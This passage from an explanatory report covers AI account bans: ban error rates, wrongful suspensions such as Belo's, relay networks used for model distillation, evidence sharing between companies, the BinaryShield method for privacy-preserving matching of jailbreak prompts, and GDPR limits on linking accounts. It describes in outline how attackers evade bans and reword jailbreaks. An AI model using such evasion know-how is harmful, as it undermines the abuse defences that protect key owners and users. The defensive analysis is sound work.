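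Anthropic overturned about 0.4 percent of its bans, or 42,000, in the first half of 2026, but that figure leaves out any wrongly banned users who didn't appeal. The success rate among appeals, 11 percent, is probably higher than the share of all bans that were mistaken, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone running a relay with thousands of disposable accounts. If 11 percent of all bans were mistaken, the total would be 1.2 million. The real number could be between those two totals or outside them, since the people who decide appeals also make mistakes. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff re-examine a random mix of banned and unbanned accounts without knowing which were which.

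The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. Many of those decisions concerned individual posts, so the figure is a poor guide to bans by AI companies.

The law behind those appeals, the EU's Digital Services Act, also requires companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain Claude.ai features in the EU, so it can't supply an error rate for API accounts or clusters. OpenAI may provide more evidence. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier on August 31, 2026. Companies in that tier must pay for an independent audit every year.

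### What a mistaken ban costs

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. NDTV reported that Anthropic cited unspecified policy violations and later restored access after the suspension proved to be a false positive. Belo's technology chief complained that the only way to appeal was through a web form. Tom's Hardware thought an automated system was probably to blame. Banning a cluster of accounts can do much more harm than banning the same number of unconnected people, because a firm that loses one account can share the others, while a firm that loses all of them has to stop work.

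Mistakes can also have simpler causes. In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that a fault had led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI restored the accounts but didn't say how many it had suspended by mistake.

The harm also depends on what else the account is used for. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer who lost a whole Google account in November while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google said that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake and that the ban was unrelated to AI use. It restored the account within a day, but by then millions of people had seen the developer's post. Sharma points out that most people can only use the appeal form.

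Google says it normally warns a user who misuses Antigravity or its Gemini models, then disables only that service for them. Under the decision rule, Google can therefore act on weaker evidence, because users no longer lose their email and photos if it makes a mistake.

Identity checks can also do more harm than the table suggests. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic's policy restricts access by location and doesn't mention citizenship. A passport is weak evidence of where someone lives. Anthropic had not commented, and the users' complaints can't rule out other reasons for the bans.

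In a letter about the ban, Anthropic's security team told a user in Georgia that automated systems had detected many signals of a violation and that staff had confirmed them. The letter didn't specify the violation. Users can't easily rebut an accusation without knowing what they allegedly did, but a detailed explanation would show a real attacker which traits to change.

### Banning an organisation instead of single accounts

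Anthropic tries to ban the organisation behind a set of relay accounts instead of each account separately. In February 2026, it described relay networks that spread their accounts over its own API and several cloud platforms and replaced each account it banned. Banning one such account prevents very little harm, so it may not be worthwhile even if the operator is certain about the account. Banning all of an organisation's accounts together prevents more harm and makes it harder for the organisation to work out how accounts were detected by comparing the banned ones with those still active.

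This works only if the operator finds all the accounts, and Alibaba still had a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. But the campaign continues while the operator looks for them. Alibaba's campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, so two more weeks of investigation would have let it collect about 22 million more. Anthropic doesn't always wait until it has identified the actor. It says it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts once it is confident that they belong to an illicit distillation campaign.

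The main risk is that one wrong conclusion affects every account at once. If an operator bans accounts one by one, it can learn from a run of successful appeals that its method is faulty before it has banned thousands. It could get a similar warning by first banning only the 50 accounts it is surest about, but that would also alert a real attacker.

If Anthropic blames the wrong Chinese laboratory, the laboratory may lose little, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The innocent people most at risk in that case are the owners of the stolen keys the relay was using. A wrongly blamed European software firm would have much more to lose than the laboratory, as Belo's experience suggests.

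An operator can use some defences without deciding who is an attacker. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. However, honest developers lose the full reasoning too.

### Sharing evidence with other companies and the police

Operators that share evidence can learn more about actors who use several AI services. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

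An operator decides what to share based on what the recipient can do with it. In the fake dating app case, Anthropic gave other AI laboratories details of how the actor had used their models. It told Apple and Google which publishers were behind the apps and how the apps evaded store review. It published only the domains, addresses and app names that others could use to recognise the operation.

The police also receive data by other routes. US companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to law enforcement. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 such reports and OpenAI made 126,597. About 84 percent of Anthropic's reports came from comparing hashes of uploaded files with hashes of known illegal material. Governments also request data directly, and in the same six months OpenAI received 146 requests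 for content, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests.

Sharing indicators can spread mistakes. In the ferry case, an operator that relied only on addresses might have reported the practice manager's home connection as the thief's. Other companies might then have blocked her too, and the first operator could have mistaken their blocks for independent confirmation. Operators should therefore share each indicator with its date, its source and their confidence in it.

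### BinaryShield

Prompts are harder to share than hashes of known images because they may contain private information, and a hash of a prompt can't be used to find near-copies. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose sharing a fingerprint of the prompt's meaning instead. They work at Microsoft and designed the method for a company whose own AI services can't share users' prompts with each other for legal or privacy reasons.

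When one service's filter flags a prompt, BinaryShield replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders. An embedding model then turns the text into a list of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. BinaryShield records a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for the rest, so (0.4, −1.2, 0.1, −0.3) becomes 1010. It then flips some of these bits at random, so it might send 1000 instead.

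Each bit has a 1 / (e^α + 1) chance of being flipped. The company chooses α, and a lower value gives more privacy but less accuracy. At α = 2, about 12 percent of the bits flip. If two services each add their own noise to a 768-bit fingerprint of the same prompt, the results differ in about 161 bits. Two random fingerprints would differ in about 384. The receiving service counts the fingerprints in its own logs that differ little enough from the one it received, and reports back only that count.

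Gill and colleagues tested whether BinaryShield could match attack prompts with reworded versions. Both BinaryShield and SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, were almost perfect when only a few words changed. When a language model paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield's F1 score was 0.94 and SimHash's was 0.77.

In a second test, the researchers searched for attacks among up to 100,000 prompts, most of them ordinary ChatGPT conversations. With 100,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first in 79.2 percent of searches and in the top five in 92.9 percent. Embeddings without the privacy steps reached 85.3 and 96.5 percent, but took 38 times as long to search. With stronger privacy (α = 1) and 50,000 prompts, BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first in only 44 percent of searches.

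These results would be hard to repeat in a real log. The paraphrase test had equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, and its results imply that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8 percent of the unrelated ones. At that rate, a search of 100,000 unrelated prompts would return about 8,000 false matches. Looking only at the top five results limits the false matches to five, but every attack in the search test had a match, and in a log without one, all five results would be wrong.

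All the prompts were in English, and GPT-4o wrote the variants, so real attackers' rewording may be harder to match. Gill and colleagues didn't test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, and they warn that personal details may survive the first step. Even if reconstruction is impossible, anyone with the same software can check a guess by fingerprinting a suspected text and comparing the two fingerprints.

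A match is also weak evidence that two attacks came from the same actor, since strangers can copy the same jailbreak. BinaryShield is therefore better suited to warning other services about an attack than to deciding whom to ban.

### The privacy objection

Tools for linking attackers to their accounts can also link other people to theirs. A dissident hiding from a government may use a VPN, a disposable email address and a rented phone number, just as an attacker would. A security researcher may test the same malicious prompt from several accounts. Tools that recognise an author's writing may even work better on journalists and activists than on criminals, because models mostly recognise the writing of people who have published a lot.

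Linking accounts also creates a new record. Once an operator has grouped someone's work account with an anonymous one, a government request about the work account might also expose the anonymous one, which it would not have done before.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a device fingerprint or a profile of someone's writing style is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even without a name. An operator therefore needs a legal basis for linking accounts. It will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of these. But it must weigh those interests against users' rights, collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Prompts can also reveal a person's health, religion or political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strongly.

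Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Losing access to a chatbot might be serious enough if the person needs it for work, but probably not if they only use it for recipes. Where the law allows such automated decisions, it requires safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply if one AI company banned people mainly because of another company's risk score.

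Defenders of linkage reply that an operator can't protect the victims of stolen keys or fraud without comparing accounts, and that safeguards can limit the harm to everyone else. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* calls for restricted access to style fingerprints. It suggests keeping them only as long as the analysis needs and deleting those from ordinary sessions first. It also advises against linking users across customers' systems without explicit rules. For this kind of linking, it suggests methods like private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

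Restricting access to logs protects users from curious employees, but not from a court order. Deleting logs quickly protects users from both, because no one can read or hand over a deleted log. However, it makes slow campaigns harder to find and leaves a wrongly banned user with less evidence for an appeal.

Human review is useful only if the reviewer can disagree with the software. An analyst who sees only a list of suspicious signals will probably confirm them. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* recommends also showing analysts the traits that produced the score, the score's confidence level and some representative sessions. The analyst should also see evidence against the link, such as the practice manager's requests for help with a newsletter about ticks.
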